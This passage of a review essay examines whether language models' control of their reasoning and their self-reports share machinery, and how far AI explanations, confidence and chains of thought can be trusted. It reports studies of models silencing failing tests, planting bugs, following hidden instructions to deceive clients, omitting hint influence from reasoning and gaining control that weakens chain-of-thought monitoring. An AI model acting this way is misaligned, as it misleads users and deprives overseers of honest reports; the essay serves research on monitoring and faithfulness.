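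A simpler explanation is that France is the answer when the model has to name the country, but an intermediate step when it has to avoid the country, because it must identify France before choosing something else. In the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Removing France early could therefore disrupt any task that uses it as an intermediate step. When France is the answer, the model still has many layers left to work it out again from the croissants and the Louvre.

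A third task, naming the capital of the country in the sentence, could decide between these explanations. France would be an intermediate step, but the model would have nothing to suppress. If early removal disrupted this task as badly as it disrupts avoidance, the result would reflect the order of steps rather than control. If it disrupted only avoidance, the case for separate machinery would be much stronger.

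Naming a country isn't self-report either. The model is answering a question about a sentence, and its internal state has no bearing on which answer is correct. To test self-report, researchers would have to ask the model whether France had come to mind while it was choosing another country. If France were removed early, a model that monitors itself might answer no.

### What post-training adds to the workspace

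Post-training also seems to separate control from self-report. Gurnee and colleagues compared an assistant with its base model and found meaningful J-space contents in both. They call the base model's J-space "load-bearing", meaning that the model relies on it, but the comparison they describe uses lens readings rather than swaps.

The lens listed different words for the assistant and the base model. In two versions of one prompt, a user mentions taking 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and says the pain is gone. While the assistant was still reading that sentence, its lens listed "safe" for the ordinary dose and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the overdose. The base model's lens listed words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses. When users mentioned a death in passing, words of sympathy appeared earlier in the assistant's lens than in the base model's, although both models went on to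 offer condolences.

These reactions are judgements about the user, so they are not self-monitoring. A base model predicts both the user's next word and the assistant's. After post-training, the model no longer has to predict the user's words and can use them to prepare its reply, which may be a simple explanation for the reactions.

Role-play gives somewhat better evidence. The researchers had the model play 40 characters, including a cynic and a demon, and gave it 12 long conversations in which the assistant gradually drifts out of character. At the start of the assistant's turn, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly in the assistant's lens. Neither word ranked highly when the assistant was speaking as Claude, or at any point in the base model. The researchers infer that the assistant represents its coming reply as different from what it would normally say. But anyone who read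 the conversation could see that the assistant was out of character, so the model didn't need privileged access to notice. And since the lens lists words that a model is disposed to say, "disclaimer" might show only that post-training has taught the assistant to add disclaimers.

Only the thought-suppression experiment concerns a state that isn't visible in the text. The assistant used words such as "damn" much more often than the base model, but both almost always failed to suppress the concept. This suggests that post-training increased the signs of monitoring without improving control. However, the task was so hard for both models that a modest improvement in control might not have shown up.

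### A workspace first and self-monitoring later

Dehaene and Naccache interpret the comparison using their own theory. They think the base model already has C1, the global availability of information, but doesn't seem to have C2, self-monitoring, which post-training then begins to add. They call this one of the most arresting results in the research, though they consider the signs of C2 still preliminary.

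C1 is not the same as control, so this isn't quite the claim that control comes first and self-knowledge later. Self-knowledge needs both C1 and C2, so a base model would have one of the two. Post-training could supply the other by changing what enters an existing workspace, without building new machinery. In that case, control and self-knowledge could share a mechanism but have developed separately.

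The most direct support for C2 is weaker than Dehaene and Naccache's commentary suggests. They describe "damn" as emerging after the model fails to suppress a thought, as an error signal would, but Gurnee and colleagues have not shown that the failure causes "damn" to emerge.

Dehaene and Naccache say that researchers still need to find out whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence, its detection of errors, and the limits of its knowledge. Psychologists use these signals to study self-monitoring in people, and the signals matter more to a user than whether a model registers that it is playing a demon. If the J-space does encode confidence, researchers could swap high confidence for low and see whether this changes both what the model says about its certainty and whether it abstains. This would test for shared machinery much more directly than swapping sports or countries.

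They also propose tests of C1 borrowed from work with people and animals. One tests whether a model can hold information across a gap. In a version Lindsey suggested, sequences that begin with "violin" always end with "river", with a varying number of other words in between. Preliminary results indicate that removing J-space contents makes the model worse at predicting "river" when the gap is long, but not when the two words are adjacent. This matters for control because following a goal often means remembering it while doing something else. Another proposed test compares predicting the next item from the last few items with predicting it from the pattern of the whole sequence. In people, predicting from the whole pattern requires awareness.

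Their commentary grew out of several rounds of discussion with Lindsey while the research was still changing, and Anthropic ran some of the experiments at their suggestion, including the one on naming and avoiding. Dehaene also acknowledges using Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft. The exchange probably improved the experiments, but the commentary is not an independent replication, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence for the same conclusion.

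### What the lens can miss

The method favours the conclusion that control and report share machinery. The lens finds representations that make a model more likely to say a word. When the researchers test whether a model can hold a thought, they measure control by whether a word appears in the lens, so they look for control among the things the model can say. A model might also regulate how carefully it checks its work, or how much weight it gives a source, through signals that don't correspond to any word. The lens would miss that kind of control, which could well be separate from self-report. The clamping results partly address this problem, because the researchers derived those concept vectors without the lens, but the tests still concerned concepts that are easy to name.

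The lens also misses words longer than one token. Gurnee and colleagues built an extended version for about 12,700 words that handles longer ones much better, though it sometimes skips ahead to the answer. Replacing one short word with another can also fail. Replacing one country with another gave the expected new answer in 42 of 48 trials, but replacing one number word with another never did at the normal strength. The model may do some calculations with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent those numbers in the J-space in a way the lens doesn't capture.

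This limitation matters a lot when comparing base and post-trained models. A base model could have a signal that its last answer was probably wrong, even if that signal doesn't resemble "damn", "fail" or any other word. Post-training might then attach words to the signal rather than create it. Either way, the lens would show self-monitoring in the post-trained model and none in the base model.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. The company has released its code, its prompts and a version of the lens for open models, so other researchers can check whether the pattern holds beyond Claude. Open models also allow a test that doesn't need the lens. Zou and colleagues identified gate heads in Llama 3.1 8B that affect whether it reports an injection, and Ji-An and colleagues' neurofeedback method measures how well a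 model can shift its activations on request. If switching off the gate heads stopped the reports but left this control intact, control and self-report would have at least some separate parts. If control got worse too, and switching off random heads didn't have the same effect, that would be better evidence of shared machinery than any that has come from studying the J-space.

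## Does training one capability change the other?

Researchers can look for a link between control and self-report by training a model on one of them and measuring both before and after, as well as by switching off parts of the model. Training is a stronger test than comparing different models, because the trained and untrained copies differ only in the extra training.

A weakness of this test is that fine-tuning, or extra training on a narrow task, often changes other abilities too. Suppose a model's self-reports improve after fine-tuning but its control gets worse. To find out whether the first change contributed to the second, researchers would need a third copy of the model, fine-tuned just as much on an unrelated task. They would also need to measure control, which several studies that trained self-report didn't do.

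### Reporting the weights behind a choice

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini random preferences and then asked the models about them. The models learned to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five features of the options.

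If condos had only two features, Macbeth's weights might be 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area. A condo that scores 0.9 for height and 0.5 for area is worth 80 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.5 = 52 to him. One that scores 0.4 and 0.1 is worth 28, so he picks the first. The models were given 50 choices like this for each character, but never the weights.

The researchers then had the models make new choices and worked out from them which weights the models were using, which were close to the intended ones. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they would weigh each feature. The answers correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the fine-tuning, the same models' answers correlated at 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models weren't just guessing what people usually want.

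In this first stage, the researchers trained only the choices, but the reports changed too, which is some evidence of coupling. In an earlier experiment that Plunkett and colleagues build on, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky or cautious choices, and the models could then report which tendency they had. Having a preference is different from controlling one's reasoning, but these results show that training only behaviour can also change self-description.

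In the second stage, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Measured by the squared correlation, the reports now accounted for more than half of the variation in the weights, up from less than a third.

The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled. For choices by 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The models may have become better at detecting how they decide, or they may only have learned to use the scale from −100 to 100 more sensibly. Anyone with common sense could also guess many of these preferences, so it would help to know how well a different model guesses them.

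It is also unclear whether the models observed their own decisions or stored a fact about them. They couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because they never chose and reported in the same conversation. But the training on Macbeth's choices might have left behind a fact such as "Macbeth wants high ceilings", along with the habit of choosing that way. Plunkett and colleagues leave this open, and Singh and colleagues raise the same possibility. A researcher could test this by changing the model's activations for a single conversation so that ceiling height counts for less in its choices, then asking about the weights. If the reported weights stay the same, they probably come from a stored fact.

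None of these experiments tested control. A model that reports its weights more accurately may be no better at ignoring ceiling height when a user asks it to.

### Predicting an answer and knowing whether one has it

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers without giving the answers. According to Plunkett and colleagues, each model predicted its own outputs better than other models could. Stored facts are a less likely explanation if the questions are new, but the models may not have observed much of their own reasoning either. A model asked whether its answer would begin with a vowel could silently work out "Oslo" and say yes. Such self-simulation, which Binder and colleagues acknowledge would be enough to explain the result, gives a model privileged access to what it would say but no knowledge of why.

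Better self-prediction might still help with control. Ackerman's Second Chance Game requires a model to anticipate its earlier answer and then avoid it, so running the game before and after Binder's training would test this.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to say whether they could answer a trivia question. They asked each question twice in separate conversations, once for the answer and once for a yes or no on whether the model knew it. Their main score is

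d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model says "yes" to questions it gets right, and the false alarm rate is how often it says "yes" to questions it gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ turns each rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. With rates of 80% and 40%, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. A model that says "yes" equally often to both kinds of question scores 0, however confident it is.

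Park and colleagues trained a model by making many copies with slightly different random changes to the weights, scoring each one, and moving the model's weights towards those of the copies that did best. A copy earned one point for a right answer and one for correctly saying whether it knew the answer.

| Model | d′ before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 → 0.93 | 42.9% → 41.9% |
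| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 → 1.02 | 35.7% → 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 → 0.94 | 50.4% → 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 → 0.92 | 46.5% → 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 → 0.89 | 53.7% → 55.6% |

After training, these small models were about as good at this as GPT 5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95). Most of them also answered more questions correctly, but the training rewarded correct answers too, so this isn't evidence that self-knowledge makes a model better at the task. The smallest Qwen model's self-knowledge improved a great deal while its accuracy fell slightly.

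The researchers had good reason to reward both correct answers and accurate self-reports. A model rewarded only for accurate self-reports could get a perfect score by deliberately answering every question wrong and always saying it didn't know, which would make it useless.

In one check, Park and colleagues taught a model invented facts, then trained its self-knowledge on real trivia. The model also became better at judging its knowledge of the invented facts. A memorised list of familiar topics doesn't easily explain the gains, because the model had to use something about its own learning, or at least about how it processed those questions.

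They come closest to testing control with a prompt, not used in training, that lets the model either answer or say "I don't know". They report that their checks, including this one, support a general improvement. But saying "I don't know" is both a way of declining and a self-report, so a model could improve at it without getting better at control more broadly. A more informative test would be whether the trained models decline more often when a wrong answer carries a larger penalty. The models that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested mostly failed to do this.

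### Detecting interference without resisting it

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained self-report and then tested something much closer to control. They fine-tuned seven open models to report concepts injected into their activations. On 121 concepts absent from the training data, Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%. It named the right concept in 71.2% of cases and raised no false alarms. The weakest model, Llama 3 8B, reached 43.3%.

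These reports can't come from a stored fact, because the right answer depends on what the researchers inject in each trial. But the skill is narrow: the trained Gemma 2 9B detected most vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those in its training and almost none of the others, even at the same strength. Singh and colleagues set aside fine-tuned models because the training may build a mechanism for the task and reveal nothing about a general capacity. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, training a single fixed list of numbers to add to the model's activations raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. This makes it less likely, for at least some models, that training builds the mechanism, since such a small change could hardly create a detector from nothing.

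Fonseca Rivera and Africa then tested whether models that could detect injections could also resist them. They asked 150 factual questions and injected a vector that pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often the push succeeded, averaged over six strengths.

| Model | Before detection training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
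| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

All five models became easier to influence. The researchers conclude that detection and resistance are separable, and they suggest that the signal behind the report doesn't feed back into the computation that produces the answer.

The increase is hard to interpret because an incoherent reply doesn't count as a successful push. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent, so some of its apparent resistance was a failure to produce a coherent answer. The trained version stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer more often.

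The fine-tuning also did a lot of general damage. Gemma's score on school maths problems dropped from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23% with nothing injected. The same amount of irrelevant fine-tuning might also have made the models easier to influence. Weaker fine-tuning would make a fairer test, since applying only 70% of the changes to Gemma's weights kept detection at 77% and brought the maths score back to 66.5%.

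It also matters whether the models detected the vectors that pushed them toward wrong answers. Their detection depends on a vector's direction, and a vector for a wrong answer might not point the same way as the concept vectors used in training. A model can't use detection to resist an injection it hasn't detected, so the best test would compare its resistance on trials where it reports the injection with its resistance on trials where it doesn't.

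Even with these problems, five models learned to detect injections, some of them very well, but none became better at resisting them, a skill the training never rewarded. This fits with MIRROR, where showing models their own scores hardly changed their failures. The evidence that learning to detect interference makes a model easier to manipulate is much weaker.

### Practising a reflection nobody asks for

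The main evidence for coupling comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say in some situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks it to speak. The researchers tested this with a method they call *counterfactual reflection training*.

The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 start on ten thousand tasks and cut each attempt off at a random turn. In some, the model had already done something wrong, such as replacing a function with one that always returns "False" to silence a failing test. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection with twenty principles in its context from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. The researchers then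 trained the model to produce the same reflection without the principles. The training covered only the words of the reflection and never showed the model a better way to continue the task.

Nobody asked the model to reflect in either test. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had looked for a software bug, found none, and planted one. The model had to continue as that agent and write a short progress summary. The other test used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive. A legal assistant, for example, had to exaggerate risks so that clients would pay larger retainers. A grading model scored each reply from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication or disclosing the hidden instruction, to 1, for full deception.

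After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space before the model replied. The researchers removed the directions for such words from both the original and the trained model, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second.

| Test | Original | Trained | Original, directions removed | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
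| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Training improved both scores considerably. Removing the directions undid nearly all of the improvement on the planted-bug test and did not change the original model's score. This is good evidence that the training worked through those representations.

About three-quarters of the training benefit on the second test survived the removal. The trained model's score worsened from 0.05 to 0.23, a loss equal to about half of the gain, but the original model's score also worsened, so the gap between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the remaining benefit depends on J-space contents missing from their word list or on changes the lens doesn't detect.

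This difference matters because the second test is the better measure of control. To do well on it, the model has to set aside an instruction. The first test asks the agent to summarise what it has done, so the improved behaviour is itself a self-report. A model trained to call a planted bug deceptive when asked does not have to generalise very far to admit the bug in its summary.

The results also don't show that self-knowledge improved control. Neither test checks whether the model had become better at explaining why it acts as it does. The reflections apply principles to actions already visible in the transcript, so an outside reader could have written them. Practice in using the words is enough to explain the results. Training a model to say "honesty" in a given kind of situation makes the concept active there, which affects the reply. The researchers compare their method to work on implicit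 chains of thought, in which training on written reasoning improves later answers even when the model no longer writes the reasoning out.

Changing the reflections could show whether self-knowledge helps improve behaviour. The model could reflect on another assistant's actions, or the reflections could keep the same principles but describe the model's own actions falsely. If these versions improved behaviour just as much, the accuracy of the self-description would not explain the improvement. If they failed, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that self-knowledge affects control.

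### Training control and checking the reports

There is little direct evidence on the reverse question of whether training control makes self-reports more accurate. Liu and colleagues say in their survey that the effect of post-training on metacognition is not yet well established.

Some training affects self-report without being about it. For example, training on pairs of better and worse answers let OLMo detect injections. Further tests in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* showed that each domain of training data produced some of the effect by itself and that no single domain was necessary. Shuffling which answer counted as better removed the effect, and so did training on the better answers alone. Learning to tell better answers from worse ones may therefore help a model detect oddities in its own state. But these experiments measured only detection, so they don't show whether control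 also improved.

Better reasoning doesn't seem to improve self-knowledge automatically, and may even worsen it. Liu and colleagues cite work by Sha and colleagues, who found that long chains of thought improved performance but made it harder for models to judge whether they were right. Training small models on the written reasoning of larger ones also impaired this judgement. This isn't clear evidence that control and self-knowledge are separate, because a model can get more answers right without getting better at steering its reasoning. The study also used only tasks that involve manipulating digits.

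The survey describes a method by Ha and colleagues that separates control from reasoning more cleanly, training them as separate components so that a model stops repeating itself. The survey reports better accuracy and shorter reasoning, but these results don't show whether the model can explain why it stopped.

The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could reward a model for writing a program whenever a sum has more than twelve numbers, without stating the rule, and then ask it why it switched methods. They would know the real trigger because they had chosen it. If the model learned to switch at the right moment but still said it switched because it had spotted a mistake in its running total, the training would have improved its control without improving its self-knowledge.

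## When should a system's statements about itself be trusted?

The bookkeeper from the first section has to decide, without waiting for that experiment, how much of what her assistant says about itself to believe. It has told her why it switched methods, how sure it is of the total and what it will do next time. These statements depend on different abilities, so she may have good reason to believe one and not another.

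### Four kinds of statement

A model needs self-knowledge to reliably explain its past answers or describe its present state. An explanation such as "I wrote a program because I spotted a mistake" is reliable only if the model has information about what caused the answer. A description such as "I'm torn between two readings of this invoice" is reliable only if the model has information about that state.

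A forecast of success, such as "I can reconcile these accounts", requires knowledge of competence, which can be less specific to the system itself. Moran and Whiting's results suggest that a model may be able to forecast fairly well using only knowledge of what is hard for language models in general.

A promise about future conduct, such as "I'll ask before I delete anything", can be trusted only if it is sincere and the model has the executive control to keep it. A promise is sincere if it matches what the model is disposed to do when it makes the promise. A sincere promise can still fail if the model loses track of it forty steps into a long task.

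| Statement | What has to be true | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a past answer | The model has information about the cause | Change the stated cause and see whether the answer changes |
| Description of a present state | The model has information about the state | Change or measure the state and compare |
| Forecast of success | The model knows what it is good at | Score it on similar tasks |
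| Promise | The model is sincere and has the control to keep it | Put it in situations where breaking the promise is tempting |

Promises also have to last. Zakharova argues that language models lack the psychological continuity of a person, and cites Jonathan Birch's point that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event. Making a promise doesn't change a model's weights, so a new conversation contains no trace of it unless the software adds it to the text. If the assistant promises something on Monday and the bookkeeper opens a new conversation on Tuesday, the assistant will probably have no record of the promise.

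### Why people trust the wrong statement

A correct total makes the assistant's explanation seem more trustworthy than it is. The total shows that the method worked, but it would have been just as correct if the assistant had given no explanation. The false explanation is also one that a bookkeeper would expect, so she will probably find it as convincing as the true one.

A good explanation can similarly make a promise look safer than it is, because a system can describe a habit accurately and still have it. Gemma, for example, worked out which button to press and then pressed another. Suppose the bookkeeper shows the assistant her test results, and it correctly says that the word "audit" makes it switch and promises to write a program for every long sum. She may feel that the problem is solved because the assistant understands it, but the assistant may still switch when it sees the word.

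There is some direct evidence that explanations inflate trust. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues on the gap between what models know and what users believe the models know. People overestimated the accuracy of answers with a model's usual explanation, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. They judged accuracy better when the explanations reflected the model's own confidence.

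Users may also be treating confidence as a sign of accuracy, a habit that works better with people. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), human participants answered 66% of the questions correctly and thought they had got 70% right. Models with similar accuracy overestimated their accuracy far more. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their answers were right 79% of the time. The gap grew as questions got harder, and users are probably least able to check the answers to hard questions. The paper suggests that if people prefer confident answers, training on their preferences may teach models to sound confident.

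Models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented answers as either the model's or the user's and measured the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The gap was larger for the model's "own" answers, by an average of 9.8 percentage points or more, depending on how confidence was measured. The paper recommends putting the answer in the user's message before asking the model how sure it is. This is easy to do, but some of the benefit may come simply from lowering an overconfident model's stated confidence. That would bring confidence closer to accuracy even if it didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

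### How much a report should change your mind

Suppose an assistant is in some state, such as relying on a guess, in 10% of cases. It reports the state in 20% of those cases and in 1% of the others. These rates are made up for illustration.

In 1,000 cases, the state is present in 100 and the assistant reports 20 of them. It is absent in the other 900, and the assistant reports it in 9 of those. A report is therefore right 20 times out of 29:

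P(state | report) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.020 / 0.029 ≈ 69%

The assistant reports nothing in the other 971 cases, and the state is present in 80 of them, or about 8%. A report raises the probability of the state from 10% to 69%, while the absence of a report lowers it only to 8%. The bookkeeper should take the assistant seriously when it says it guessed, but she learns almost nothing when it doesn't say so.

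The result is sensitive to the rates.

| What changes | Probability after a report | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 8% |
| The state is present in 1% of cases | 17% | 0.8% |
| The assistant reports the state in 3% of the cases without it | 43% | 8% |
| The assistant reports 80% of the cases with it | 90% | 2% |

The third row shows why a few false alarms matter so much when the state is rare. A low false alarm rate is also hard to measure. The Claude models Lindsey tested raised no false alarms in 100 trials, but a model with a true rate of 3% would also raise none in about one such experiment out of twenty. A hundred trials therefore can't show whether a report is 69% likely to be correct or closer to 43%.

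It would be a mistake to use detection rates from concept injection when applying this calculation to ordinary conversations. Lindsey warns that injection puts a model in an unnatural setting, unlike its training or normal use. An injected thought disturbs the model's processing, and open models seem to detect the disturbance better than its source. Relying on a guess or being swayed by the word "audit" may not cause such a disturbance, so a model that detects injected thoughts may still fail to notice either.

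Zakharova doubts ordinary self-reports more generally, because she thinks they rest on public text that would support a judgement about another system just as well. Her example is an experiment by Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan in which a model estimated its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. The model could have inferred the setting from text it had already written, as it could have from any other model's text. Injection experiments show that models sometimes have information beyond the text. But in everyday use, nobody has ruled out that a given report is based only on the transcript, so a user who can read the transcript should give the report little extra weight.

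### Does the reasoning name what changed the answer?

Users of reasoning models can also read the chain of thought. To test whether it is faithful, researchers usually ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very likely caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

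In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. People still quote these figures, but both models are old now. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test of 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

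The kind of hint made a large difference too.

| What the hint claims | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

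The models acknowledged hints most often when the hints involved breaking rules and least often when they involved social pressure. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A chain of thought may therefore reveal misconduct more reliably than it explains an ordinary answer.

Young got 74.8% when he retested DeepSeek-R1 itself, so the rise from 39% to about 70% shouldn't be read as progress. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The results also depend on the choice of judge. For the main results, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which counted certain keywords as an acknowledgement and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6% overall.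 For the hint that gave the professor's opinion, the second method gave 97.3% and Sonnet gave 53.9%, presumably because a chain of thought can mention the professor without stating that his opinion changed the answer.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Answers normally leave out most of what the reasoning contains, so the missing acknowledgements needn't be a sign of the systematic suppression that Young suggests.

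*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Its test gives a model a clue to the user's preferences, such as her politics, and a question to which those preferences are relevant, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. The reasoning passes only if it records a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, and merely mentioning the preference isn't enough.

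The clue was either in the user's message or in something a tool returned, such as a search of her emails. In both cases, it was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference. All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Averaged over summaries and raw material, the difference in recording rate between clues in messages and clues from tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. This matters for assistants that read email and search files, because much of what influences them comes through tools.

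To see how often an answer follows a preference without saying so, Gema and colleagues calculate

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those record the decision, the share of all answers that follow the preference without recording the decision is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. In every model, this rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. Telling the models to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models, but in four of them mainly because they recorded less of what came from the user's message.

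In some cases where the model's reasoning doesn't mention the clue, the clue may not have influenced the answer. The researchers tested both sides of each issue, and between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference in the clue, depending on the condition. A model that picked a side for its own reasons would also match the clue fairly often. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took neither side when given no clue, but that doesn't prove that the clue caused each match.

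Most of the evidence about the most advanced models comes from their developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose and finds that none of them reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, and that Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought.

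OpenAI also reported that Astra has much more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier reasoning models were poor at this, which gave some reassurance that they couldn't easily disguise their reasoning. Here, better control makes a self-report less trustworthy, because a model that can shape its reasoning text on request may also be able to keep things out of it. Davies and Bearman point out that a model with this ability doesn't necessarily use it. Google DeepMind found no increase in control from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for the length of the reasoning.

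### Text that does some of the work

A model can need its chain of thought to get the right answer without the text showing how it got there. Similarly, a child who adds on her fingers makes more mistakes if she has to keep her hands still, but someone watching her fingers can't tell whether she is counting apples or days, or why she started from seven.

A chain of thought can help a model in a similar way. Each token adds a forward pass, so longer text lets the model do more computation, whatever the words are. Davies and Bearman cite work by Jacob Pfau and colleagues on this kind of hidden computation. The assistant might write "Let me go through these carefully" while already comparing two totals in its activations. If a researcher deleted that sentence, the answer might get worse, even though the sentence contained no information about the totals.

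A model's written reasoning can also describe steps the model really used but omit why it chose them. Suppose a model is asked whether a tenant may keep a dog. It cites a clause in the lease that permits pets and concludes that she may. The model did rely on that clause and would have answered differently without it. But it passed over another clause, against noise, because the user had said that she loves dogs, and the reasoning doesn't mention this. Every sentence in the reasoning is true, yet a reader would still misjudge what the model will tell a user who hates dogs.

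The model may also settle on an answer early and write a justification afterwards, in which case the text doesn't affect the answer. Or the exact wording may carry information that readers can't see. No single test catches all of these failures. Planted hints reveal omitted influences. Deleting or altering steps shows whether the answer depends on the text. If the wording contains a hidden code, performance should drop when the text is reworded without changing its meaning. The lease example would pass the second and third tests and fail the first.

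An incomplete account can still help detect misconduct, because a monitor needs to find only one incriminating passage. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running. But in Gema and colleagues' study, reading the chain of thought helped GPT-5.6-Luna very little in detecting tailored answers. With the reasoning available, it ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reasoning added at most 2 percentage points when the clue was in the user's message and no detectable improvement when it came from a tool.

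### When explanations do help

The best evidence for self-explanations comes from testing whether they help someone predict what a model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had 18 models make judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Five other models then predicted each model's judgement on a similar case, such as an older patient with a different kind of chest pain, once without the explanation and once with it.

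The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A gain of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it made the predictions less accurate. All 18 models had positive gains, from 11% to 37%. Using the chain of thought in place of the explanation led to the same conclusion.

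Much of this benefit doesn't require self-knowledge. When the researchers instead gave the predictors an explanation from a different model that had reached the same answer, the gain fell only slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by as little as 1.7 points for Gemma 3. So roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the predictors read another model's reasons.

The paper attributes the remainder to privileged access, but there is a simpler possibility. A doctor who believes that age matters greatly for heart disease will mention age when she explains a diagnosis and give it weight in the next one. Her explanation helps predict her behaviour because both come from the same belief, even if she has no insight into how she reached that diagnosis. A model's explanation could help predict its behaviour for the same reason. Whether the model has privileged access may not matter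 to a user who only wants to know what it will do with the next patient.

How much to trust a model's explanation depends on the subject. The average gain in predicting the model's answers from its explanations was 42.8% when the task was predicting diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so some unpredictability is unavoidable. Even so, a perfect predictor could have reached a gain of about 78% for Qwen3 32B, compared with 36% from the explanations.

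These tests gave the models no obvious reason to hide anything, so they provide little evidence about models that do have a reason. They also used models as predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test that also included human users, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes its results as positive.

### Rewarding models for admitting errors

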